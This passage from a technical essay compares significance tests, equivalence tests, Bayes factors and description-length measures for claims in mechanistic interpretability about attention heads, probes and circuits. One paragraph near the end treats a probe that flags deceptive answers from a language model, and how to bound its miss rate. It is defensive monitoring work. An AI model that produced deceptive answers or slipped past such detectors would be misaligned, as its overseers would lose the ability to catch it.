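For head B on 100 prompts, this bound is 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18 logits. For head A it is 0.33, and for a head with an estimated effect of 3 logits it would be slightly above 3. If researchers could choose the margin after seeing the data, they could pick one just above the bound and declare any head equivalent to zero. The 5% limit on false declarations holds only if the margin is chosen independently of the result, and Patra and Jha list choosing it afterwards as one way the limit can fail.

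Over repeated samples, the bound is guaranteed to fall below the true size of the effect at most 5% of the time. It therefore supports the claim that the effect is smaller than 0.18 logits, but whether 0.18 logits is negligible is a separate judgement.

Ferrara doesn't choose a margin in the calculation, but still has to judge how small an advantage is too small to matter when describing the models' answers as equivalent to guessing. That judgement is easy to accept because any usable detector would need an advantage many times larger than 0.11 percentage points. A similar judgement would be much harder to accept for head B on 100 prompts, where the bound is 5% of the model's usual score. A researcher who fixed a margin in advance can also report the bound. With 1,600 prompts, head B passes at the planned margin of 0.10, but readers with a stricter margin, such as 0.05, can see from its bound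 of 0.083 that the data do not meet their standard.

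## Bayesian comparison of rival mechanisms

A significance test or an equivalence test examines one claim about one effect. Researchers who disagree about a mechanism usually have two or more specific proposals, and an experiment may fit all of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend choosing interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results. In their example from neuroscience, neurons on both sides of a mouse's motor cortex become active before a planned movement in a way that predicts it. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. These results fit the account in which the two sides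 are partly redundant and each can restore the other.

Patra and Jha distinguish claims that compare explanations from claims that an effect exists. Bayesian model comparison is designed for the first kind.

### Seventeen successes in twenty

Suppose two researchers agree that an attention head matters for the indirect object task but disagree about how. Under mechanism A, patching the head should change the model's answer on 90% of prompts. Under mechanism B, other heads often compensate for the patch, so the answer should change on only 60%. The researchers patch the head on 20 prompts, and the answer changes on 17.

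The likelihood of a mechanism is the probability it gives to the observed data. For A and B the likelihoods are

C(20, 17) × 0.9^17 × 0.1^3 = 0.190 and C(20, 17) × 0.6^17 × 0.4^3 = 0.012.

The Bayes factor is their ratio, about 15 in favour of A. To get from there to the probability of a mechanism, the researchers need a prior, which is how probable they considered each mechanism before the experiment:

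posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

If researchers considered A and B equally probable before seeing the data, A now has a probability of 94%. If they considered B ten times as probable as A, A now has a probability of 61%. The Bayes factor is the same for both priors, so researchers who disagree about the prior can still agree on how much the data should change their odds.

Separate significance tests would give a similar answer here, since the one-sided p-value is 0.016 for B's prediction and 0.32 for A's. They would be less helpful with 16 successes, because the p-values would be 0.051 for B and 0.13 for A, and the tests would reject neither prediction at the 0.05 level. The Bayes factor would be 2.6, which is weak evidence for A.

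### The cost of a vague prediction

Few mechanisms predict an exact success rate. If B allowed either 60% or 80%, with equal prior probability, its likelihood would be the average of 0.012 and 0.205, or 0.109, and the Bayes factor for A would fall to 1.7. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. For a continuous range of rates θ, the average becomes an integral:

marginal likelihood = ∫ P(data | θ) × prior(θ) dθ.

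The table shows the result when every rate in B's range is equally probable beforehand.

| Success rate under B | Marginal likelihood of B | Bayes factor for A |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 60% | 0.012 | 15.4 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.020 | 9.4 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.095 | 2.0 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.048 | 4.0 |

Extending the range upwards helps B, because it adds rates that fit the data well. Extending it down to zero halves B's marginal likelihood, because the added rates almost never produce 17 successes.

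The version in the last row allows a rate of 85%, which fits the data better than A's 90%. The data still favor A by four to one, because this version gives the same probability, 1/21, to every number of successes from 0 to 20. Had the patch succeeded only 12 times, the data would have favored this version by more than 100 to 1. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which a model gives the data a low probability if it is so simple that it can hardly produce them, or so flexible that it could have produced many other datasets just as easily.

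### Description length

A Bayes factor can also be expressed in bits. The best possible code uses −log₂ p bits to record an outcome of probability p. Recording which of the 20 patches succeeded takes 12.55 bits with a code based on A and 16.49 bits with one based on B. The difference is 3.94 bits, which gives the same Bayes factor of 2^3.94, or about 15.

Voita and Titov (2020) applied this idea to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a network's activations, while only the sender has the labels. If a probe predicts the labels well, the sender can transmit them in fewer bits, but the sender also has to transmit the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits.

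Voita and Titov's online code indirectly includes the bits needed to describe the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, and sender and receiver both train a probe on them. The probe's predictions then shorten the code for the next block, and the process repeats with more data each time. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of each label's probability given the earlier labels. If the probe averaged its predictions over all plausible weights after every label, the total code length would therefore be exactly −log₂ of the marginal likelihood. Voita and Titov train an ordinary probe after each block, so their code lengths approximate this value.

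Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a random label. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe was 96.3% accurate for the random labels and 93.7% accurate for real parts of speech. By accuracy, the embeddings appeared to contain more information about the random labels. The description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones, the order one would expect. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight and description length in none.

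Voita and Titov also compared trained layers with random ones, keeping the trained embeddings in both cases. These are their results for parts of speech, where compression is how many times shorter the code is than one that treats all tags as equally probable:

| Activations | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 91.3% | 462 | 24.5 |
| First layer, random | 95.7% | 294 | 38.5 |
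| First layer, trained | 97.8% | 192 | 58.8 |

They consider the code lengths more informative than the accuracies, which look almost the same for trained and random layers. But the probe mislabeled nearly twice as many words with the random layer as with the trained one (4.3% against 2.2%), while the code for the random layer was only 1.5 times as long. The results on random labels are better evidence for their method.

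This comparison also depends on the unit. The random layer achieves 41% of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings when measured by compression, but 62% when measured in kilobits. Voita and Titov conclude from the compression figures that the random model gains less than half as much from context as the trained one.

If the code lengths were exact, the gap of 102 kilobits would correspond to a Bayes factor with more than 30,000 digits. The dataset has about two million labels, so the gap is only 0.05 bits per label. A Bayes factor grows with the amount of data, much as a p-value shrinks, so it does not replace an effect size.

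The trained layers had the shorter code in 27 of 28 comparisons, which covered seven tasks, two layers and two kinds of code. The exception was the variational code for the second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. It was 56.8 kilobits long for the trained layer and 54.3 for the random one, while the online code was 55 for the trained layer and 65 for the random one. The variational code sends a distribution over the probe's weights, and its length is an upper bound on −log₂ of the marginal likelihood. Subtracting one upper bound from another does not reliably give a log Bayes factor, because one may be much looser than the other.

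### Bayesian probes

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, start from a puzzle. In classical information theory, processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so BERT's activations contain no more about parts of speech than the raw text. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure how much a learner gains from the activations after seeing N labelled examples:

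information = (average surprise without the activations) − (average surprise with them).

Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to the correct label. Information is the drop in average surprise when the learner sees the input, and it can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner assigns a probability of 2/3 to their matching. The learner's average surprise at the second coin is 1 bit without seeing the first and 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the information is −0.085 bits.

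Pimentel and Cotterell found something similar when they trained probes on the grammatical relations between words. With few examples, activations from BERT and similar models made the predictions worse than ignoring the activations altogether. FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, helped even with little data. Pimentel and Cotterell blame overfitting, since the activations have many dimensions and the prior on the probe's weights is weak. They also used only the most probable weights instead of averaging over the posterior. Averaging would have made the predictions from few examples more cautious, so this shortcut may partly explain why the activations made them worse.

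Immer and colleagues estimated the marginal likelihood of each combination of activations and probe on 28 tasks, tuning the priors on the probes' weights to maximise it. Random vectors never beat pretrained ones, but they were a very weak baseline because each example had a fresh random vector, which contains no information. A transformer with random weights would be a stronger baseline because its activations still identify the words. Even against the random vectors, the pretrained ones were barely better on two tasks about whole sentences.

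Bayesian methods suit probes because a probe already gives a probability for every label, so the likelihood is available without extra work. But the hypotheses in these studies are about how easily a probe can read a property from the activations, not how the network computes it.

### Posteriors over circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes extending the approach to explanations in general. Researchers would define a set of candidates, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and a prior that might favour sparse or modular ones. They would then specify how probable the results of interventions are under each candidate, and calculate a posterior over the set. If several candidates fitted equally well, the posterior would stay spread across them, making the ambiguity visible.

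A posterior would also help researchers choose the next experiment. If A is true in the patching example, the evidence takes about 13 prompts on average to reach 20 to 1. An intervention that succeeds 90% of the time under A and 10% under B would take about two. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which two small networks have identical inputs and outputs but different wiring. No number of input-output trials can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

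*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* only sketches its proposal and calculates no posterior. Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that computes a Bayes factor between two circuits or a posterior over circuits or features. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report any uncertainty for the circuits they discover.

Some recent methods use parts of the Bayesian approach. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes a network under many different settings and scores each edge by how often it survives. It likens these scores to posterior probabilities, but an edge that survives in 90% of settings does not have a 90% probability of belonging to the true circuit, because all the settings could share a bias. *IBCircuit* (2026) places a normal prior on the circuit and learns how much noise each component can tolerate, but it uses the prior to search for a circuit rather than to compare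 rival ones.

He and colleagues come closest, with a ratio that resembles a Bayes factor:

E = (marginal likelihood over all success rates) / (highest likelihood under any rate that makes the claim false).

E divides the average likelihood by the highest likelihood under the null hypothesis, whereas a Bayes factor would use an average in the denominator too. Using the highest value makes E an e-value, so its limit on the error rate holds for any prior. For the claim that the patch succeeds more than 60% of the time, 17 successes in 20 trials give E = 0.048 / 0.012, or about 3.9, well below the 20 needed at the 0.05 level.

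He and colleagues applied the method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most two heads carries the answer, meaning that copying their outputs from another prompt changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Models with almost the same accuracy sometimes had different circuits. Three models from one family recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the smallest sufficient set had two heads in one model and three in the other two.

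The method also gives each candidate set of heads a weight, which works somewhat like a prior. With badly chosen weights, a certificate requires more interventions but is no less reliable. In the audits, equal weights for all possible sets would have required 3.4 times as many interventions in the median case.

These certificates show that a few heads are enough to change the answer. Two researchers who disagree about what those heads compute could both accept that result, so the certificates do not fully compare rival mechanisms.

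### Priors that few researchers can justify

In the example, the Bayes factor for A ranged from 2 to 15 depending on the rates that B allowed. No theory of transformers determines which rates B should allow, so a researcher who prefers A can make B look worse by defining it badly. With a very wide prior, a Bayes factor can favour a null hypothesis that a significance test rejects, a conflict known as Lindley's paradox. Patra and Jha note that Bayesian probabilities are consistent given the model and the prior, but are only as good as those assumptions.

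Advocates reply that a prior at least makes the assumption visible, and that researchers can report the Bayes factor for several priors. In the table above, A comes out ahead under every prior, though by a factor of only 2 under one of them. If the order had changed with the prior, 20 prompts would have been too few to decide between the mechanisms.

*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) gives a more technical reply about nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that affect the data but are not themselves of interest, such as how much results vary between prompts. It argues that if a reader learns only the reported Bayes factor, not the full data, the report can correctly describe what that reader should believe without a prior for these unknowns. This leaves fewer priors to defend, but it does not supply B's success rate, which is what the researchers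 disagree about.

### Writing down a likelihood

Most proposed mechanisms don't specify a likelihood. The claim "the name movers copy the remaining name" implies that a patch should usually work, but not how often. Taken literally, it might imply that the patch always works, and then a single failure would give the mechanism a likelihood of zero. The researcher has to add an error rate, and the Bayes factor depends on that rate as well as on the mechanism.

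The likelihoods above also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 20 prompts came from one template and contained only as much information as 10 independent ones, the Bayes factor would fall from 15 to roughly its square root, 4.

Simulation can avoid part of the problem. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) approximates Bayes factors between biological models without evaluating their likelihoods. Researchers could try the same with any mechanism precise enough to run as a program, provided the program also simulates how a real network departs from the mechanism. The hard part is deciding how large that departure can be before the mechanism counts as wrong.

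### When every candidate is wrong

A Bayes factor compares candidates only with one another. Suppose the researchers extend the patching experiment to 200 prompts and the patch succeeds on 160 of them, or 80%. The Bayes factor is now about 12,000 in favour of A. But if the true rate were 90%, as A predicts, 160 or fewer successes would occur less than once in 50,000 experiments. A is therefore almost certainly wrong, even though it fits the data far better than B. Andrew Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have objected to choosing models by posterior probability partly for this reason, and want researchers to check whether a model could have produced the data.

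That check is close to a significance test with the favoured mechanism as the null hypothesis. It resembles the way physicists use such tests, which Meehl admired.

Researchers can also keep adding candidates. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model generates formulas for a set of scientific data, and the system fits them, calculates their posterior probabilities and chooses the next experiment. The language model then uses the remaining errors to generate more formulas. According to the paper, the probabilities apply only within the current pool, which need not include the true formula. A posterior of 99% for one of three circuits likewise depends on the assumption that one of the three is right.

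### Regions of practical equivalence

Some Bayesians prefer estimating the size of an effect to computing Bayes factors. The psychologist John Kruschke has promoted a version in which the researcher first defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of values too close to a reference value for the difference to matter. The researcher then calculates a 95% credible interval from the posterior, which contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the prior. If the interval lies entirely inside the region, the researcher accepts the reference value for practical purposes. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher rejects the value, and if it overlaps the edge, the question stays open.

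The researchers can start with a prior in which all success rates are equally probable and count any rate within 5 percentage points of a mechanism's prediction as matching it. After 17 successes in 20, the posterior probability is 37% that the rate matches A's prediction of 90%, 3% that it matches B's 60%, and 60% that it matches neither. The first two figures favour A by about 12 to 1, similar to the Bayes factor, but the third is a reason to consider that both mechanisms may be wrong.

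Estimation is usually less sensitive than a Bayes factor to very wide priors, but a narrow prior can decide the result. In the previous section's example, ablating a head on 100 prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.08, and effects within ±0.10 counted as negligible. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so the effect may or may not be negligible. If the researcher instead believes beforehand that such effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.07 to just under 0.10, and the effect counts as negligible.

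An equivalence test could not have supported that conclusion with 100 prompts. The Bayesian analysis supports it because the prior's 95% interval, from −0.098 to 0.098, was already inside the region before any prompts were run. Researchers who use such a region should therefore report the conclusion that follows from the prior alone.

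## The same data analysed in four ways

Two invented results show where the four approaches agree and where they conflict. In both, a researcher patches one component of a network and counts how often the patch moves the logit difference towards the right answer. If the direction of the effect were random, this would happen on half the prompts.

- Component A favours the right answer on 50,400 of 100,000 prompts, or 50.4%.
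- Component B favours it on 14 of 20, or 70%.

The calculations treat the prompts as independent.

### Component A

If A's true rate were exactly 50%, the expected count would be 50,000, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 158. The observed count is 400 higher, or 2.53 standard deviations, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.011.

The standard error of the observed rate is 0.158 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 50.4% ± 1.96 × 0.158, or 50.1% to 50.7%.

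For the equivalence test, suppose the researcher decided beforehand that a rate within one percentage point of chance is negligible. The 90% interval also runs from 50.1% to 50.7% after rounding, well inside the range from 49% to 51%, and the p-value for equivalence is 0.00007.

The Bayes factor compares a rate of exactly 50% with a uniform prior over all rates. If the rate is 50%, the probability of exactly 50,400 successes is 0.000103. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 100,000 has the same probability, about 0.00001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 10 in favour of chance, and someone who started with even odds would now give chance a probability of 91%.

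The significance test is consistent with the equivalence test but harder to reconcile with the Bayes factor, which favours the hypothesis that the significance test rejects.

### Component B

If the true rate is 50%, the probability of 14 or more successes in 20 is 0.058, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.115. The Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to correct for the small sample, runs from 48% to 86%. The equivalence test gives p = 0.97. No result from 20 prompts could have passed this test, because a margin of one percentage point requires at least about 6,800 prompts. The Bayes factor is 1.3 in favour of an effect, which is hardly any evidence.

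| | A: 50,400 of 100,000 | B: 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 50.4% | 70% |
| p-value for a rate of exactly 50% | 0.011 | 0.115 |
| 95% interval | 50.1% to 50.7% | 48% to 86% |
| Within one point of chance? | Yes (p = 0.00007) | Not shown (p = 0.97) |
| Bayes factor, uniform prior | 10 for chance | 1.3 for an effect |

B's result is inconclusive under all four methods, but B's observed distance from chance is 50 times A's. A researcher who kept only significant results would therefore pursue the wrong component.

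### Comparing A with random components

Now suppose the researcher patches several hundred random components on the same 100,000 prompts, and they favour the right answer 50.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average might exceed 50% because many parts of a network carry a little information about the answer.

A's rate is 0.4 points above chance but only 0.1 points above the random components' average of 50.3%. That difference is a third of a standard deviation, and if the random components' rates are roughly normally distributed, about 37% of them score higher than A. Treating the average as known gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.4 points for A's advantage over it. The p-value of 0.011 was correct, but it came from comparing A with a rate of 50%, which gives little evidence about whether A is unusual among components.

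B's rate is 19.7 points above the same baseline, or 66 of the baseline's standard deviations. The 66 is misleading because the researcher measured the random components on 100,000 prompts and B on only 20. The random components' rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 points if they were also measured on 20 prompts, and B would be only 1.8 standard deviations above their average.

### Lindley's paradox

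The conflict over A is an example of Lindley's paradox, which the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1957. According to *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021), Harold Jeffreys had already derived it in 1935, and it was central to the Bayesian tests he developed.

A's data are 24.5 times as probable at a rate of 50.4%, the best fit, as at 50%. But the alternative hypothesis in the Bayes factor averages the data's probability over all rates from 0% to 100%, using a uniform prior. Only rates between 50% and 50.8%, which make up 0.8% of that prior, fit the data better than 50% does. Most of the others make the data practically impossible, so the average is lower than the probability under exact chance.

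The disagreement grows with the sample. These three results are all 2.53 standard deviations above chance:

| Successes | Rate | p-value | Bayes factor for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 of 1,000 | 54% | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| 50,400 of 100,000 | 50.4% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 5,004,000 of 10,000,000 | 50.04% | 0.011 | 103 |

At a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor in favour of chance grows with the square root of the sample size. Jeffreys thought any sensible measure of evidence should behave this way, since the same number of standard errors corresponds to a smaller departure from chance as the sample grows. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) cites a test of extrasensory perception with a p-value well below 0.05 and a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no such ability.

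#### How much the prior matters

The 10 to 1 in favour of chance depends heavily on the uniform prior, which treats a rate of 90% as no less likely than 51%. A researcher who expects small effects could use a normal prior centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of τ. Patra and Jha give the formula for this case:

Bayes factor for chance = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(SE² + τ²)),

where SE is the standard error and z is the number of standard errors from chance. For A, with SE = 0.158 points and z = 2.53, the results are:

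| Prior for A's rate if it is not exactly 50% | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Normal, τ = 0.2 points | 4.4 for an effect |
| Normal, τ = 0.5 points | 5.5 for an effect |
| Normal, τ = 2 points | 1.9 for an effect |
| Normal, τ = 5 points | 1.3 for chance |
| Normal, τ = 10 points | 2.6 for chance |
| Uniform, 0% to 100% | 10 for chance |

The Bayes factor switches between favouring an effect and favouring no effect at a τ of about 3.9 points. The most favourable normal prior gives a Bayes factor of 5.9 in favour of an effect, so the choice of prior can change it by a factor of 60. For B, by contrast, no normal prior centred on 50% gives more than about 1.7 in favour of an effect.

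When a prior is much wider than the standard error, doubling its width roughly doubles the Bayes factor in favour of chance. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) credits this point to Maurice Bartlett, who noticed in 1957 that Lindley had left the width out. This dependence on the prior's width can surprise people used to Bayesian estimation, where the influence of the prior normally fades as data accumulate.

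#### Ways out of the paradox

One way to resolve the conflict is to collect more data. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that if the true value differs from the null hypothesis, the test statistic cannot stay fixed as the sample grows. If A's true rate is 50.4%, a million prompts should put the observed rate about 8 standard errors above chance, and the Bayes factor would then favour an effect by around 100 billion to one, even with the uniform prior. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the Bayes factor would typically favour chance by several hundred to one. Prompts take little enough compute for this to be practical.

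Jeffreys expected serious conflicts to be rare, and advised anyone who met one in a large sample to suspect that the observations were correlated. Prompts built from the same template could easily be correlated. If A's 100,000 prompts carried only as much information as 300 independent ones, as in the earlier example with 15 templates, A's rate would be 0.14 standard errors above chance and the conflict would disappear.

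*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size. These priors remove the paradox and the dependence on sample size, but a researcher who has expectations about the size of a component's effect would have little reason to adopt one.

Replacing the null hypothesis's exact value with a range seems more useful here. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that this can avoid the paradox. Wagenmakers and Ly show that a range is not always enough. If the sceptic's prior is merely more concentrated around zero than the proponent's, a Bayes factor can still conflict with a p-value for exactly zero. To avoid that conflict, the significance test has to use the wider null hypothesis too.

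The random components provide another null hypothesis, that A is an ordinary component whose measured rate comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 50.3% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Under this hypothesis, the two-sided p-value is 0.74, and the Bayes factor against a uniform prior is about 126 in favour of A being ordinary. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.6 points (two standard deviations) gives the same result, because the 90% interval for A's advantage over the average random component, −0.2 to 0.4 points, falls within the margin. Most of the conflict over A therefore came from testing whether its rate was exactly 50%.

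### Where the methods really differ

The methods often agree when skilled people use them. In *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios*, van Dongen, van Doorn and colleagues (2019) gave four teams of statisticians the same two datasets, one on an allergy drug and birth defects and one on brain activity and stress. The teams used significance and equivalence tests, confidence intervals, Bayes factors and Bayesian estimation. They largely agreed that the data were inconclusive, much as with B, but then argued at length about which approach was right. Lakens, who was on one of the teams, suspected that results might vary more within an approach than between approaches. A's Bayes factors are a good example of variation within an approach.

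#### Is exact zero a serious hypothesis?

A Bayes factor for exact chance is only worth computing if the rate might really be 50%, or so close to it that the data can't be used to detect the difference. Cousins finds that physicists and statisticians tend to disagree about such hypotheses. Many physicists believe that the mass of the photon is exactly zero, because this follows from a theory that has survived decades of testing. But the statistician Joseph Kadane reported in 1987 that in about 15 years of looking, he had found only one precise null hypothesis he could seriously believe, which came from a test of an astrologer.

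For most network components, Kadane's attitude seems more appropriate, because an exact balance between helpful and harmful effects would be a coincidence. Even a component with no path to the output would not score 50%, since patching it would not change the logit difference. The hypothesis becomes more plausible if the researcher pairs each prompt with one in which the right and wrong answers are swapped, because a component that always pushed towards the same word would then score exactly 50%.

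#### Does anyone have to decide?

Christian Hennig and Lakens analysed the data together, but in the discussion that van Dongen and colleagues report, they disagreed about using p-values to guide decisions. Hennig thought p-values should only indicate how compatible the data are with a model. Someone writing about B can report the interval from 48% to 86% and leave the question open, but anyone who has to choose today whether to remove B from the network needs a rule, even if it is only to keep every component until there is better evidence.

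#### Who sets the margin or the prior?

A passes the equivalence test with a margin of one point but would fail with a margin of half a point. Similarly, its Bayes factor can favour either hypothesis, depending on the prior.

Lakens and Hennig faced the same problem with the allergy drug. Their equivalence test ruled out a difference of 10 percentage points in birth defects, a margin borrowed to illustrate the calculation. They expected even a 5-point difference to be unacceptable in practice, and the data did not rule that out, so they called the result inconclusive although the test's p-value was below 0.001. Choosing a suitable margin required medical knowledge as well as statistics.

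#### Which error costs more?

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, show that much of the apparent difference between methods comes from their thresholds. They repeated a simulation study that had recommended Bayes factors over equivalence tests, but adjusted every method to the same maximum rate of false declarations of equivalence. The most powerful frequentist equivalence test, regions of practical equivalence, and Bayes factors for a range of negligible effects then performed almost identically. The two one-sided tests procedure was weaker in small samples. Holding the error rate at 5% required Bayes factor thresholds from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. The simulations covered only comparisons of two normally distributed groups. They also used ranges instead of exact zero, so they do not remove Lindley's paradox.

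A fixed error rate and a fixed Bayes factor are therefore different policies. If the costs of the two errors are known, a Bayesian can derive the threshold from them and act as if there is an effect when

Bayes factor for an effect > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × prior odds for chance.

If the prior odds are even and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. B's weak 1.3 is above both thresholds, so it is enough to act on.

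### Exploring, publishing and relying on a detector

For exploratory work, Patra and Jha recommend descriptive estimates, followed by validation on data held back from the search. B, but not A, has an estimated effect large enough to deserve another look. But if B was the best of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, its 14 successes are unremarkable, since about 8 heads would score that well by chance. Testing B on 100 new prompts takes little compute, and if its true success rate is 70%, an ordinary significance test would detect the effect about 98% of the time.

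Before publishing a claim that A or B is part of a mechanism, the researcher should fix the comparison in advance and report the component's advantage over random components with an interval. A's advantage of 0.1 points would not support the claim, and a headline based on p = 0.011 would mislead readers. An equivalence test would support the opposite claim, that A is no more important than most random components.

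A Bayes factor is more useful when rival mechanisms make specific predictions. If a theory had predicted beforehand that patching B would succeed on 70% of prompts, the 14 successes would favour that theory over chance by 5.2 to 1, compared with 1.3 to 1 for the uniform prior.

Using a detector for safety means deciding whether it is reliable enough, and missing a dangerous case may do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a probe is meant to flag deceptive answers from a language model, and it catches 14 of 20 known examples. The one-sided 95% lower limit for its detection rate is 49%, so it might miss half of all deceptive answers. Even catching all 20 would only show, with the same confidence, that it detects at least 86%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. A detector that caught 50,400 of 100,000 would have a precisely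 measured detection rate but still miss nearly half of all deceptive answers.

The people who would be harmed by a miss, not the detector's developers, should set the required detection rate before the test. They also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before someone reviews an answer. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile when the probe's score is at least 10 times as likely for a deceptive answer as for an honest one. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the score must be at least 100 times as likely.

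## Problems that no choice of statistic removes

All four approaches assume that the data contain as much information as the sample size suggests, and that only one explanation fits them. If either assumption is false, replacing a p-value with a Bayes factor or an interval does not help. On this view, the dispute over p-values covers a small part of what can go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly accepts that standard statistical practice can deal with noisy estimates, but describes the lack of identifiability as a deeper problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the chosen kind would not single out one explanation.

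### Ten thousand tokens from fifty responses

Error bars are often too narrow because researchers count related data points as independent. Activations at different tokens of the same response, for example, are related. In one demonstration, R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answered 50 multiple-choice questions. The experimenter saved the layer 10 activations at every token, more than 10,000 of them, and trained a linear classifier to tell which response each token came from. The classifier was over 90% accurate on tokens held back from training, compared with 2% for guessing.

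The classifier did so well because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. A random split puts some of a response's tokens in the training data and others in the test data, so the classifier is tested on responses it was trained on. This can also inflate the test accuracy of a probe for something else, such as whether the model's final answer will be right, because all the tokens in a response have the same label. A probe that identified the response for 90% of tokens, gave those tokens that response's label and guessed for the rest would score 95%, even if the activations contained no information about correctness. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all the tokens from a response on the same side of the split.

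A proper split corrects the accuracy but not the error bar. Suppose the probe is now right on 5,400 of 10,000 tokens, with 200 tokens from each response, and the correlation between its successes within a response is 0.5. By the formula given earlier for prompts that share a template, these tokens contain about as much information as 100 independent ones. Here are the four analyses with each sample size:

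| | Treated as 10,000 independent tokens | Treated as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for a rate of exactly 50% | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.42 |
| 95% interval | 53% to 55% | 44% to 64% |
| Within five points of chance? | Yes (p = 0.02) | Not shown (p = 0.42) |
| Bayes factor, uniform prior | about a trillion for an effect | 6 for chance |

Every method gives a misleading answer in the first column, and the Bayes factor changes the most. The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per response and treat the responses as the sample. If a correlation is positive in 18 of 20 responses, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0004. If it is positive in only 11, the test gives p = 0.82, even though pooling thousands of tokens from the same responses could make the correlation look highly significant.

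### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary when the data or the settings change. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object identification, greater-than comparison and subject-verb agreement.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, so this variation is not alarming in itself. But exact calculations are slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, with a method called edge attribution patching. The standard deviation of these estimates was often larger than their mean, which would put the standard error over 100 prompts above 10% of the mean.

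Turning scores into a circuit magnifies the noise, because each edge is either included or left out. Suppose two edges have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the circuit will include the weaker edge 24% of the time. With a standard error of 0.10, that rises to 36%.

To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset with replacement and looked for a circuit in each. They also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. These are the averages over models and tasks:

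| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Inputs where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and an overlap of 0.79 means they share about 88%.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that rewording affects the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects individual edges. The table is weak evidence for this, because fresh datasets have sampling noise too. For a simple average, two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size, so something else must explain part of the gap. Perhaps the fresh datasets were larger. The paraphrase figures also leave out the verb task, where the circuits in at least one model were very inaccurate.

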